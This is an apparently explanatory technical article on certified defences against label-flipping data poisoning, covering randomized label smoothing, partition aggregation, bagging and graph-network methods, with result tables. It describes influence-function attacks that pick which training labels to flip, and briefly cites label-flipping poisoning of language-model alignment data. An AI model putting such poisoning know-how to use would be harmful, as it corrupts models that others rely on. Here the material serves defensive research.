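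Some test points get no useful bound. If the average noisy score is only just above one half, the smallest value of $e^{\psi(t)}$ may exceed 0.5 even though most votes are correct. The algorithm then sets p to one half, which gives a radius of 0, and still predicts according to the sign of t. That prediction may differ from the true majority vote, because an average can lie above one half when most of the individual scores lie below it. The general sampling procedure abstains in the equivalent situation, but Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted a prediction for every test point to measure clean accuracy. The radius can also be 0 when there is a clear majority. At q = 0.4, for example, no label flips are certified if the vote share is below about 69%.

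A certificate therefore describes the majority vote, which the algorithm bounds but never computes. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in principle choose flips that loosen the Chernoff bound instead of those that change the vote most, though they doubt this would achieve much. If the attack worked, the algorithm might return a radius of 0 and a prediction that disagrees with the majority. A positive radius rules out such a disagreement, so a cautious defender would treat radius-0 predictions as unprotected.

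The small values of q that gave the largest radii in the 1,000-label example cause numerical problems. A failure probability of e^−3912 is about 10^−1699, while the smallest ordinary double-precision number is near 10^−308. The calculation fails well before that limit, because double precision rounds a vote share within about 10^−16 of 1 to exactly 1. The radius formula then takes the logarithm of zero, and a program that doesn't check for this would report an infinite radius. Computing the radius from the logarithm ψ(t), without computing p, avoids this failure, since $-\log(4p(1-p))$ is always at least $-\psi(t) - \log 4$.

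Rosenfeld and colleagues used mpmath, a Python library that calculates to any chosen number of digits. Below q = 10⁻⁴, the number of digits needed grew so fast that minimizing the bound took too much computation. This limit may have reduced the robustness they could certify. On Dogfish, where the task is to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 training photographs, q = 10⁻⁴ was the smallest value they report, and it gave the most certified test points at every number of flips they list from 10 upwards.

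### Why regularization enlarges the radius

The penalty λ is usually there to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. Here it also affects how many flips the defender can certify, because it changes how the weights are spread over the training labels. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and slightly weaker relative of the Chernoff bound, shows the connection. If the average noisy score is $\bar s$, then

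$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong vote}) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,(\bar s - \tfrac12)^2}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right).$$

The sum of squared weights is larger when most of the weight is on a few labels than when it is spread across many. In the 1,000-label example at q = 0.4, equal weights give an exponent of 20. If instead 100 of the messages have a weight of 0.01 each and the other 900 have none, the average score is still 0.6, but the exponent falls to 2 and the certified radius drops from 117 flips to 4. The learner really is less robust in this case, because 50 flips are enough to produce a tie, compared with 500 under equal weights.

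Ordinary least squares tends to produce large, uneven weights when the training inputs barely vary in some direction, because fitting the labels along that direction requires magnifying tiny differences between inputs. If d is the total spread of the training inputs in one direction (a singular value of X), that direction contributes to the weights in proportion to 1/d without the ridge penalty and d/(d² + λ) with it. The penalty therefore mainly shrinks contributions from directions with little spread. With λ = 1, the factor falls from 10 to 0.099 for a direction with spread 0.1, but only from 0.1 to 0.099 for one with spread 10.

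Rosenfeld and colleagues plot the effect of regularization on MNIST 1/7, the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. Without regularization, clean accuracy was almost 100%, but the certificates covered far fewer flips. Regularization lowered clean accuracy moderately and substantially raised certified accuracy at almost every number of flips. They conclude that the unregularized learner was not robust enough to the random flips, so its votes were closer. Mohgaonkar and colleagues find the same tendency in kernel regression, a relative of ridge regression that works with similarities between inputs. When λ is low, a few label flips can easily change the model's predictions. Because they count the necessary flips without any random noise, their result suggests that a higher λ makes the learner itself more robust and doesn't only help the Chernoff bound.

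A larger λ is not always better, since it also shrinks every score towards zero, and a shrunken score for a class-1 input lies closer to the threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues set

$$\lambda = (1+q)\,\frac{\hat\sigma^2 k}{2n}\,\kappa(X^\top X),$$

where the condition number κ measures how unevenly the training inputs spread across directions, and $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the noise in the labels from the errors of an unregularized fit. With more than two classes, regularization made little difference. They suspect that the noise estimate was inaccurate there.

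The noise estimate also leaves a small gap in the proof. The smoothing theorem compares the votes of one fixed base learner on two sets of labels. But $\hat\sigma^2$ depends on the labels, so an attacker who flips some of them also changes λ and therefore the base learner. Recomputing λ for every noisy copy would make the theorem apply, but the score would no longer be a weighted sum with fixed weights. A few flips among thousands of labels should hardly change λ, so the practical effect is probably small. A defender who wants the guarantee to hold exactly can choose λ without looking at the labels.

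### Features the attacker cannot touch

The same reasoning applies to the feature map. If a defender trains a network on the poisoned labels and uses its internal representation as h, each flip changes the features of every example, so the weights are no longer fixed. The certificates therefore need label-free features, which the defender learns without the labels that may be corrupted. Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain them differently for each data set:

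| Data set | Source of the features |
|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | A network trained on the other eight digits (50 features) |
| MNIST, all ten digits | Independent component analysis, which splits images into statistically independent parts (30 features) |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR, which learns from images without labels (reduced to 128 features) |
| Dogfish | A network trained on ImageNet with every dog and fish removed |
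| IMDB film reviews | Word vectors learned from Google News, averaged over each review |

Poor features don't invalidate a certificate, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the classes are separable or how the data are distributed, but they do lead to close votes and small radii. For the task of classifying all ten MNIST digits, there were no other digits to learn features from, so the researchers used the independent components. The film reviews had the noisiest features, since most words in a review have nothing to do with whether the writer liked the film. Dogfish had too few images for deep learning without labels. When the researchers replaced its ImageNet features with ones learned from small patches of the training images, certified accuracy fell.

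Some of these features were learned from labels, though not from the ones under attack. The MNIST 1/7 certificates assume that the labels of the other eight digits have not been tampered with, and the Dogfish certificates assume the same of ImageNet's labels. The threat model excludes attackers who can alter that data, and the flip budget does not count changes to it.

The certificate also assumes that the training inputs are unaltered. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their defence covers clean-label attacks too, in which an attacker alters an image slightly and leaves its label correct. They argue that changing an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to changing the label until it no longer fits the image. This is doubtful for the certificate, because its proof covers only label flips. A flip leaves the weights of the training examples unchanged, whereas an altered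 image changes a row of X and, through $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$, the weight of every example.

### Replacing the linear layer with a deep network

The smoothing theorem also holds for a deep network trained end to end, which learns its features and its final layer together from the labels. The features may depend on the labels as long as the defender retrains the whole network for each noisy copy. However, the defender can no longer compute the vote as a weighted sum and has to sample instead. Sampling can certify at most the radii in the first table, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

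The votes are likely to be closer as well. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error and then failed on new data. A network that can memorize any labels can also memorize the defender's random flips. Ridge regression with 50 features and 13,007 training labels cannot memorize the flips, so it has to average over them. Rose and Oprea combined label noise with random subsampling of the training set and found that label noise improved their certificates only on tasks with two classes. They call label noise "especially destructive" because the label is the learner's only source of supervision, while an input still holds plenty of information after noise is added to each of its features.

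For very wide networks the weighted sum comes back. As the layers of a network grow towards infinite width, training it on a regularized squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression with a particular measure of similarity, the neural tangent kernel. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use this equivalence to certify networks. If Q holds the similarities between training examples and $Q_x$ those between the training examples and the new input, the weights are

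$$\alpha = (Q + \lambda I)^{-1} Q_x.$$

These weights are the same as those of Rosenfeld and colleagues when $Q = XX^\top$ and $Q_x = Xh(x)$, so their Chernoff bound would also work for wide networks.

The equivalence is exact only at infinite width, so for a real network the certificate is an approximation that improves as the network gets wider. The matrix Q has an entry for every pair of training examples, which comes to 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran kernel regression on an undivided training set only for MNIST 1/7. Their networks were trained on features learned in advance without labels, not on raw images, and the CIFAR-10 network had a single hidden layer with no nonlinear activation.

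## How many flips are certified, and what it costs in clean accuracy

The number of flips that smoothing can certify varies widely between data sets. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 67% of test images against 1,000 flips, or 7.7% of the training labels, in their easiest task, telling handwritten ones from sevens. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell to chance before the attacker had changed 1% of the labels. All these radii come from the KL formula and the Chernoff bound. For the two-class tasks, the tight bound would certify roughly twice as many flips from the same vote shares.

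### Ones and sevens

MNIST 1/7 has two classes, 13,007 training images and 2,163 test images. The base learner uses the 50 features learned from the other eight digits. The table gives certified accuracy in percent and also lists each number of flips as a share of the training labels. The last row is the accuracy of an undefended network after an attack with that many flips.

| | 1 flip (0.01%) | 10 (0.08%) | 100 (0.77%) | 500 (3.8%) | 1,000 (7.7%) | 1,500 (11.5%) | 2,000 (15.4%) |
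|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 74.7 | 57.3 | 46.8 | 40.9 |
| q = 0.4 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| q = 0.45 | 78.5 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 59.5 |
| q = 0.475 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Undefended | 99.0 | 98.2 | 91.6 | 46.7 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 0.65 |

Clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't say which value of q produced the 94.5%, but it was presumably 0.3, the only setting that certifies 94% of images against even one flip.

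At q = 0.3, certified accuracy drops below the constant classifier's 50% between 1,000 and 1,500 flips. At q = 0.475, certified accuracy is only 73% with no labels flipped, but it is still 64% when the attacker has flipped 15% of them.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, while the undefended row is an upper bound, because a better attack could do more damage. At 100 flips, the smoothed classifier gets at least 89.2% right and the undefended network at most 91.6%, so either could be more robust. At 500 flips, the smoothed classifier is certain to be more robust, with at least 74.7% against at most 46.7%. A defender who expects an attacker to change less than 1% of the labels therefore gives up almost five points of clean accuracy for a guarantee they may not need against the attacks known in 2020.

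### How the attacks worked

The undefended models were neural networks trained on clean data. Rosenfeld and colleagues then froze every layer except the last, so the attacker's flips could affect only that layer. Each undefended model was therefore a logistic regression on fixed features.

They chose which labels to flip using influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how much a change to one training example would alter the model's loss on one test point. For Dogfish, they flipped the most influential label, recalculated the influences for the last layer, and repeated. After each flip they noted every test point whose prediction had changed, so an attack aimed at one photograph could also count against others. They also tried the reverse of each attack. For MNIST 1/7, they added a second method, which flips the labels of training images in order of their distance from the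 test image in feature space, and kept the better attack for each test image.

If an attack with 20 flips succeeds, the exact radius is at most 19, but if it fails, flipping a different 20 labels might still have worked. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks rudimentary and expect that others could improve them.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, used a related method against logistic regression on loan records, film reviews, essays, hate speech and tweets. They estimated how much relabelling each training example would change the predicted probability, then selected the most influential examples until their estimated combined effect was enough to reverse the prediction. For many test points, this required fewer than 2% of the training labels. They claim in the abstract that relabelling so few examples can "always" flip a prediction,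 but when they retrained the model on the changed labels, the prediction flipped for only 39% to 87% of test points, depending on the data set and features.

Confidence was a poor guide to robustness in these tests. Yang and colleagues found that relabelling a few training examples could overturn some hate-speech predictions the model had made with high confidence. In a demonstration, they deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of 9,632 training examples. The resulting model classified "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech, and correcting a single training label reversed that prediction.

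### Dogs and fish

Dogfish has two classes, 1,800 training photographs and 600 test photographs. The base learner uses the ImageNet features.

| | 1 flip (0.06%) | 10 (0.56%) | 25 (1.4%) | 50 (2.8%) | 75 (4.2%) | 100 (5.6%) | 150 (8.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.0001 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 32.7 |
| q = 0.001 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 69.7 | 59.2 | 47.5 | 30.2 |
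| q = 0.01 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 75.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 | 42.5 | 23.7 |
| q = 0.05 | 93.7 | 78.3 | 70.3 | 55.7 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 15.8 |
| Undefended | 93.7 | 29.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With at most 23 flips per test point, or 1.3% of the labels, the attack could break more than 99% of the undefended model's predictions. With the same number of flips, the smoothed classifier with q = 0.0001 certified 81.3%. A better attack could only lower the undefended model's accuracy, so this comparison is much more reliable than the one at 100 flips on MNIST 1/7. The 93.7% for q = 0.05 at one flip looks like a copying error, because it equals the undefended figure to four digits, while the other entries in that row are the lowest of the four rows.

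Smoothing may account for little of the difference between the two models. They use different pretrained networks, and one fits a logistic regression while the other fits a ridge regression with its own penalty. At q = 0.0001, the defender flips an average of 0.18 labels per noisy copy, and 84% of the copies contain no flips, so the majority vote almost always matches what ridge regression would predict without smoothing. At this noise level, smoothing mainly serves to prove robustness that the base learner already has.

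### Ten classes and film reviews

The other three data sets gave smaller radii relative to their size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 128 SimCLR features each, and the full MNIST set has 60,000 images with 30 features each. Both have ten classes. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews in two classes. One hundred flips are 0.20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, 0.17% in MNIST and 0.40% in IMDB.

| Data set | q | 1 flip | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
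|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 | 44.9 | 25.2 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 70.7 | 70.2 | 59.5 | 40.5 | 18.7 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 70.4 | 68.8 | 53.8 | 30.2 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 0.0125 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 42.9 | 33.3 | 24.5 |
| MNIST | 0.025 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 55.0 | 54.9 | 49.5 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 26.3 |
| IMDB | 0.01 | 62.7 | 59.8 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 44.1 | – |
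| IMDB | 0.025 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 44.1 | 32.9 | – |
| IMDB | 0.05 | 58.8 | 53.4 | 41.6 | 32.1 | 25.2 | – |
| IMDB | 0.1 | 75.9 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 32.6 | 21.4 | – |

On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified half the test images against 175 flips (0.35% of the labels). Their certified accuracy stayed above 10%, the accuracy of a constant classifier, up to 427 flips (0.85%). They report q = 0.12 for this result, but it matches only the row for q = 0.012. At q = 0.1, certified accuracy is below 10% by 300 flips. With ten classes and q = 0.012, certifying 175 flips requires the probability of a wrong vote to be below about 10⁻⁹⁹¹, so sampling could not have produced this certificate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues later certified some CIFAR-10 predictions against 1,000 flips, using an exact method and a different learner.

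For all ten MNIST digits, certified accuracy starts at 57% and is still 20% at 500 flips (0.83% of the training labels) with q = 0.05. A constant classifier would score about 10%.

The IMDB film reviews gave the weakest guarantees. Clean accuracy was about 79%, but by 200 flips (0.8%) certified accuracy had fallen below 50% in every setting, lower than a constant classifier would have achieved. The differences between the IMDB rows are also not very reliable. The figures that Rosenfeld and colleagues list are all whole multiples of 1/102 for q = 0.01, 1/143 for q = 0.025 and 1/262 for q = 0.05, to the four digits they give. This suggests that they evaluated these settings on a few hundred reviews at most, out of 25,000 in the test set. A random sample of 102 reviews would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

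### Where the clean accuracy goes

Three things can lower clean accuracy: the random flips, the ridge penalty, and the restriction to a linear layer on fixed features. Random flips shrink the average gap between any two classes' scores by the same factor, $1 - \frac{Kq}{K-1}$, so with ten classes the highest-scoring class stays the same for any q below 0.9. The flip probability q therefore affects the prediction only through the penalty λ, since Rosenfeld and colleagues include q in their formula for λ. They also found that the penalty made little difference with ten classes. The low accuracy on the full MNIST set must then come mostly from applying a linear model to 30 features learned without labels. An ordinary network trained on the labels classifies more than 99% of the same digits correctly.

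On IMDB too, the random flips barely reduced clean accuracy, which was 79.11% at q = 0.01 and 78.96% at q = 0.1. The linear SVM that Koh and colleagues attacked had 88% test accuracy on film reviews before the attack, so a linear model can do considerably better with other features.

MNIST 1/7 is different. Without the penalty, ridge regression on the same 50 features classified almost every image correctly, so the features are good enough. The drop to 94.5% comes from the penalty and the random flips, which make each other worse. Let s be the score of a test image with the given labels, and let A be the sum of the weights $\alpha_i$. The average noisy score is $(1-2q)s + qA$, which is above one half only if

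$$s \;>\; \frac12 + \frac{q(1-A)}{1-2q}.$$

If A is 1, q doesn't affect the threshold, but the penalty typically pushes A below 1. When A is 0.98, the threshold is 0.515 at q = 0.3, 0.54 at q = 0.4, 0.59 at q = 0.45 and 0.69 at q = 0.475. As q rises, more images from class 1 fall below the threshold, and the smoothed classifier gets closer to predicting 0 for every image.

This would explain why accuracy in the last rows of the MNIST 1/7 table starts so low and then hardly falls. A classifier that is close to constant makes many errors, but its predictions depend little on the training labels. The value 0.98 is invented, and testing this explanation would require accuracy figures for each class.

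A strong penalty does not always reduce accuracy much. Mohgaonkar and colleagues regularize an SVM so strongly that every training example gets the same coefficient whatever the labels are. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with training sets of several sizes and report that accuracy remained competitive with that under weaker regularization.

### Why the best flip probability differs

On CIFAR-10, the smallest q gave the highest certified accuracy at every number of flips that Rosenfeld and colleagues list. On MNIST 1/7, the smallest of their four q values, 0.3, was best up to 500 flips, and the largest, 0.475, was best at 1,000 or more. On the full MNIST set, q = 0.025 was best for up to 10 flips, 0.0125 for 100 and 200, and 0.05 for 300 or more.

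Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that q should be lower when the undefended classifier is easier to attack. At q = 0.1, the defender's random flips give each noisy copy of CIFAR-10 about 5,000 wrong labels, compared with 600 at q = 0.012. If a few flips can change the base learner's prediction, heavy random noise makes the vote close, even though many of the random errors cancel. They report that high values of q on CIFAR-10 reduced the predictions almost to chance and left too small a majority to certify many flips.

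Reducing q also has a drawback, because each attacked label then adds more to the divergence. With ten classes, it adds 3.9 at q = 0.1 and 6.5 at q = 0.012. On CIFAR-10, the vote became lopsided enough to offset this.

The preference for q = 0.475 on MNIST 1/7 probably has more to do with the certification threshold than with how easy the data are. Certifying 1,000 flips with two classes requires a wrong-vote probability below about 10⁻²⁹⁵ at q = 0.3, but only below about 1 in 89,000 at q = 0.475. If the classifier is drifting towards a constant answer, images of the favoured class easily meet the second condition. A defender who chose q to maximize certified accuracy at 1,000 flips would then be choosing a classifier that largely ignores the other class.

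Each row of these tables is a separate classifier, so a defender has to choose one q and can't combine the 94% that q = 0.3 achieves at one flip with the 64% that q = 0.475 achieves at 2,000.

### What one malicious annotator could flip

Many training labels come from paid annotators, any of whom could mislabel examples on purpose. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) concerns people who compare the outputs of language models, and it calls an annotator who controls only the labels arguably the most realistic attacker.

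Suppose each training example has one label, and a single malicious annotator supplied 0.1%, 1% or 5% of the labels. The table shows how many labels that person could flip and what certified accuracy remains. Where Rosenfeld and colleagues give no figure for that exact number of flips, the table gives a range between their figures for the nearest smaller and larger numbers, because certified accuracy cannot rise as the number of flips grows.

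| Data set and q | 0.1% of labels | 1% of labels | 5% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7, 0.3 | 13 flips: 89–93% | 130 flips: 75–89% | 650 flips: 57–75% |
| Dogfish, 0.0001 | 1 flip: 90% | 18 flips: 81–87% | 90 flips: 52–62% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.012 | 50 flips: 68% | 500 flips: below 10% | 2,500 flips: below 10% |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 60 flips: 50–55% | 600 flips: at most 20% | 3,000 flips: at most 20% |
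| IMDB, 0.01 | 25 flips: 59% | 250 flips: 44–48% | 1,250 flips: at most 44% |

If an annotator supplies 0.1% of the labels, most of the certified accuracy remains even if all of those labels are wrong. An annotator who supplies 1% could flip more labels than the certified radius covers for nearly every CIFAR-10 prediction, but for few Dogfish predictions. One percent is 500 labels in CIFAR-10 and 18 in Dogfish.

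Shares in real data sets can be much larger than 5%. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) counts how many examples each annotator produced in three language data sets.

| Data set | Examples | Annotators | Share of the most productive annotator | Examples from that annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | about 1,310 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | about 1,900 |
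| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | about 38,600 |

The five most productive annotators of CommonsenseQA wrote about 70% of it. The annotators wrote the questions or sentences as well as the labels, so a malicious one could also change the text, and a label-flipping certificate would not cover any changes to the text. The counts still show how unevenly the work can be divided. The largest attack in the 2020 tables flips 2,000 labels in MNIST 1/7, or 15.4% of them, which is less than the top annotator's share in two of these three data sets.

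*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) covers eight other data sets with several annotators. Four show the same unevenness, with a small group producing most of the annotations. In three others, nearly every annotator labelled the whole data set. Hate-speech data sets often use small teams too. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveys such data sets and finds that, when each example goes to only some of the annotators, teams have between three and 50 members and most data sets assign two people to each example. With two people per example and the work divided equally, each annotator labels 4% of the examples in a team of 50 and two thirds in a team of three.

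Large crowdsourcing projects are at the other extreme, with each worker supplying a tiny share of the data. Geva and colleagues mention one in which 33,000 workers contributed 1.7 million examples, an average of about 50 each, or 0.003% of the total. *dopanim* (2024) explains that spreading a limited budget over many people leaves few annotations per person. But a small share can still be many labels. According to *QuMAB* (2025), CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, had 2,571 annotators who gave about 200 labels each. If one person could flip 200 labels in the CIFAR-10 training set, only 45% of predictions would still be both correct and certified.

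In CIFAR-10H, each annotator would have had little influence, because every image received about 51 labels. When a data set uses the majority label, one annotator can change it only where the others are almost evenly split. The flip budget is then the number of final labels the annotator can change, which may be far below the number of labels they gave. In *Web(er) of Hate*, 13 hate-speech data sets had only one annotator per example at some stage, so they lacked this protection at that stage.

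Annotators often can't choose which examples they label either, whereas the certificate covers flips to any r labels in the training set. In the earlier example of a filter that uses the labels of the 101 most similar training messages, an attacker has to flip 51 of those labels. An annotator who received a random 1% of the training messages would probably label only one or two of the 101, even if they labeled thousands of messages in total. The certified radius is very cautious for such an annotator. It is less cautious for a spammer with many accounts, who can send messages similar to the one they want to get through and then report them all as legitimate.

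## Certificates from splitting or subsampling the training set

In label smoothing, every training label can affect every vote, and the defender's random flips mask the effect of any single label. Another family of defences leaves the labels unchanged and limits how many votes each one can affect. The main defence in this family against label flipping is Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation (SS-DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). Its certified radius comes from counting votes, without random noise.

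### One flip changes at most one vote

The defender sorts the training examples by their inputs alone and assigns them in turn to k disjoint parts, then trains one classifier on the labels in each part. The k classifiers vote on the test point, and the class with the most votes wins, with ties going to the lower-numbered class.

Since the sorting ignores the labels, a flip cannot move an example to another part. Training is also deterministic, so a part whose labels have not changed always produces the same classifier. An attacker who flips r labels can therefore change at most r votes. Each changed vote can leave the winner and go to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If $n_c$ classifiers vote for the winning class c, the certified radius is

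$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if class c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a spam filter's training set is split into 100 parts, with one classifier trained on each, and "not spam" is class 0 and "spam" is class 1. If 70 classifiers vote for spam and 30 against, the radius is (70 − 31)/2 = 19.5, rounded down to 19, because a 20th flip could produce a 50–50 tie, which goes to the lower-numbered class, "not spam". If the 70 votes were for "not spam" instead, the radius would be 20. With k parts, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than k/2 flips.

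At q = 0.4 and a 70% vote share, label smoothing certifies only one flip with the KL formula. A single attacked label can slightly shift every vote in label smoothing, but it can change only one vote in 100 in SS-DPA. Adding parts lets SS-DPA certify more flips, reaching 199 with 1,000 parts and a 700–300 vote, while adding retrainings in label smoothing only makes the estimate of the vote share more precise.

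SS-DPA makes no assumptions about how the classifiers work, so they can be deep networks of any design. For the same reason, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out, its certificate has to assume that one flip is enough to change a classifier's vote. The certificate therefore doesn't count the extra robustness of a classifier that would withstand several flips, although exact methods can recover some of it.

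### CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts

With 1,000 parts, the method certifies 50% of CIFAR-10 test images against 392 label flips. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this result. A radius of 392 requires a gap of at least 784 votes, so for half the test images, at least 784 of the 1,000 classifiers chose the correct class, even though each was trained on only 50 labels, about five per class.

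Classifiers with so few labels can agree this often because each one can learn features from all 50,000 images without using their labels. This is safe because a label flipper cannot alter the images. Levine and Feizi also certify predictions against attackers who insert or delete training examples. In that case each classifier has to learn only from its own part, and they certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine insertions or deletions. On another image data set, they certified half the test images against 176 label flips, and half against 20 insertions or deletions.

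Rosenfeld and colleagues certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flips, while SS-DPA certified half against 392. Most of this difference comes from Rosenfeld and colleagues' use of the KL formula, because the tight bound would certify about 350 flips from the same vote share. The two methods also used different learners, so these results don't show that splitting is inherently much stronger than smoothing.

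Splitting has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy when a linear model does badly, as on the full MNIST set, where Levine and Feizi note that label smoothing's clean accuracy is below 60%. SS-DPA can use a deep network instead, but each of its classifiers is trained with few labels. Splitting the training set into more parts raises the limit on the radius but leaves each classifier with even fewer labels.

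SS-DPA takes more computation than label smoothing with ridge regression because it trains k networks, but it trains them only once and reuses them for every prediction. Each label belongs to one part, so training all 1,000 networks uses every label once. Label smoothing with a deep network would require training on the whole data set for every vote. SS-DPA also avoids sampling error.

The same vote count can also protect against backdoor attacks, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this requires assuming the attacker's trigger does not work on a model trained on clean data.

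Finite Aggregation (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) is one of two later methods that get larger radii from a similar amount of training data per classifier. It cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several classifiers, so their training sets overlap. One flipped label can then affect several votes, but some of those votes may already be for the runner-up, and the attacker gains less from changing them. The certificate is based on which classifiers train on each piece, rather than on the assumption that every affected vote moves from the winner to the runner-up.

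Run-Off Election (Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting, in which each classifier votes for whichever of the two leading classes from the first round it rates higher. A classifier whose first choice was a third class can now add to the winner's lead. The certificate has to cover both rounds, because an attacker could also try to keep the winner out of the second one.

### When the parts become too small

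If n training labels are split into parts of m labels each, there are n/m parts and the radius cannot exceed n/(2m). This limit is 1/(2m) of the training labels, or 1% with 50 labels per part and 5% with ten. Randomized smoothing has no such limit. It certified 67% of MNIST 1/7 test images against 1,000 flips. To certify any image against that many, SS-DPA would need at least 2,000 parts, with six or seven labels each. On Dogfish, smoothing certified 52% of test photographs against 100 flips. SS-DPA would need at least 200 parts, and with exactly 200, each part would have nine photographs and every classifier would have to be right.

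Splitting the training set into small parts worked poorly in the experiments of Gosch and colleagues, who study graph neural networks. These networks classify each node of a graph by combining information from neighbouring nodes. Their main example is Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 nodes and seven classes. If 40% of the nodes have training labels, splitting them into 281 parts leaves an average of four labels per part, so a typical classifier has no examples of at least three classes. Even if all the classifiers agreed, the certified radius could not exceed 140 flips.

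In their experiments, 843 nodes (30%) had training labels. A single graph network trained on all of them had a clean accuracy of about 79%. With 80 parts of about ten labels each, the ensemble's clean accuracy was close to 40%, and with 100 parts it was just over 20%. Some of this loss may come from the training procedure, which set aside half of each part's labels to decide which version of the network to keep, leaving each network about five to learn from.

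Their remedy, Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA), adds pseudo-labels, which are guessed labels that the classifier treats as real ones. Papers tend to cite papers on the same subject, so the method first spreads each part's labels along the links of the graph:

$$S \leftarrow \alpha \tilde{A} S + (1-\alpha)\,Y.$$

S holds a score for every node and class, Y holds the part's real labels, and $\tilde{A}$ is a matrix of the links, scaled so that well-connected nodes do not dominate. The update repeats until the scores settle, for at most 100 rounds. With α = 0.9, most of a node's new score comes from its neighbours. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class then receive pseudo-labels, up to 350 across the seven classes. A graph network trains on the enlarged set, and its most confident predictions become additional pseudo-labels.

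The pseudo-labels don't weaken the certificate, because each part's pseudo-labels depend only on that part's real labels and on the graph, which a label-flipping attack cannot alter. One flip may produce many wrong pseudo-labels, but they all stay in one part, so they can change only one vote.

With pseudo-labels, the ensembles' clean accuracy generally returned to between 70% and 80%. For NodeFormer, a newer type of graph model, Gosch and colleagues report that certified accuracy with 40 parts rose from 20% to over 70%. Training took 6.4 seconds per part on Cora-ML with one older graphics card, or under nine minutes for 80 parts.

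In a two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA certified 66.5% of test nodes with 5% of the labels flipped and 36.2% with 10% flipped. The first figure had a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs. A constant classifier could score at least 50%, which is higher than the second figure. An exact certificate for infinitely wide networks gave similar results, 68.7% and 32.6%.

The method also depends on linked nodes usually sharing a class. On artificial graphs, pseudo-labels began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and they worked well once the share passed 70%. In the Cora citation network, the share is 81%. Adding too many pseudo-labels reduced accuracy. This happened on Cora-ML at 600 or more per class, because more of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

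### Drawing random bags instead of fixed parts

Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of the training set. Jia, Cao and Gong turned it into a certified defence against poisoning in 2021. The defender draws m training examples with replacement, trains a classifier on this bag, repeats the process many times and takes the majority vote. If an attacker has altered r of the n examples, a bag contains at least one of them with probability

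$$h = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^m.$$

Bags without an altered example give the same votes as before. The attack can therefore lower the winner's vote share $p_A$ by at most h and raise a rival's share by at most h. If $p_B$ is the runner-up's share, the prediction cannot change as long as

$$p_A - p_B > 2h.$$

With the 60,000 training images of MNIST and a vote of 90% to 5%, a prediction is certified against up to 1,096 altered examples for bags of 30 images, 331 for bags of 100, and 33 for bags of 1,000. Smaller bags are less likely to contain an altered example, but the classifiers trained on them are less accurate.

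For small r, h is close to mr/n, so the certified number of altered examples is about

$$r \approx \frac{n\,(p_A - p_B)}{2m}.$$

This matches the SS-DPA radius when each part has m labels and the votes divide the same way. Bagging is therefore close to a randomized form of splitting. Following Saxena and colleagues, Rose and Oprea also describe the reverse link, treating a partition ensemble as a random procedure that picks one part and trains on it. Changing r parts then changes the outcome with probability r/k, which replaces h in the condition above.

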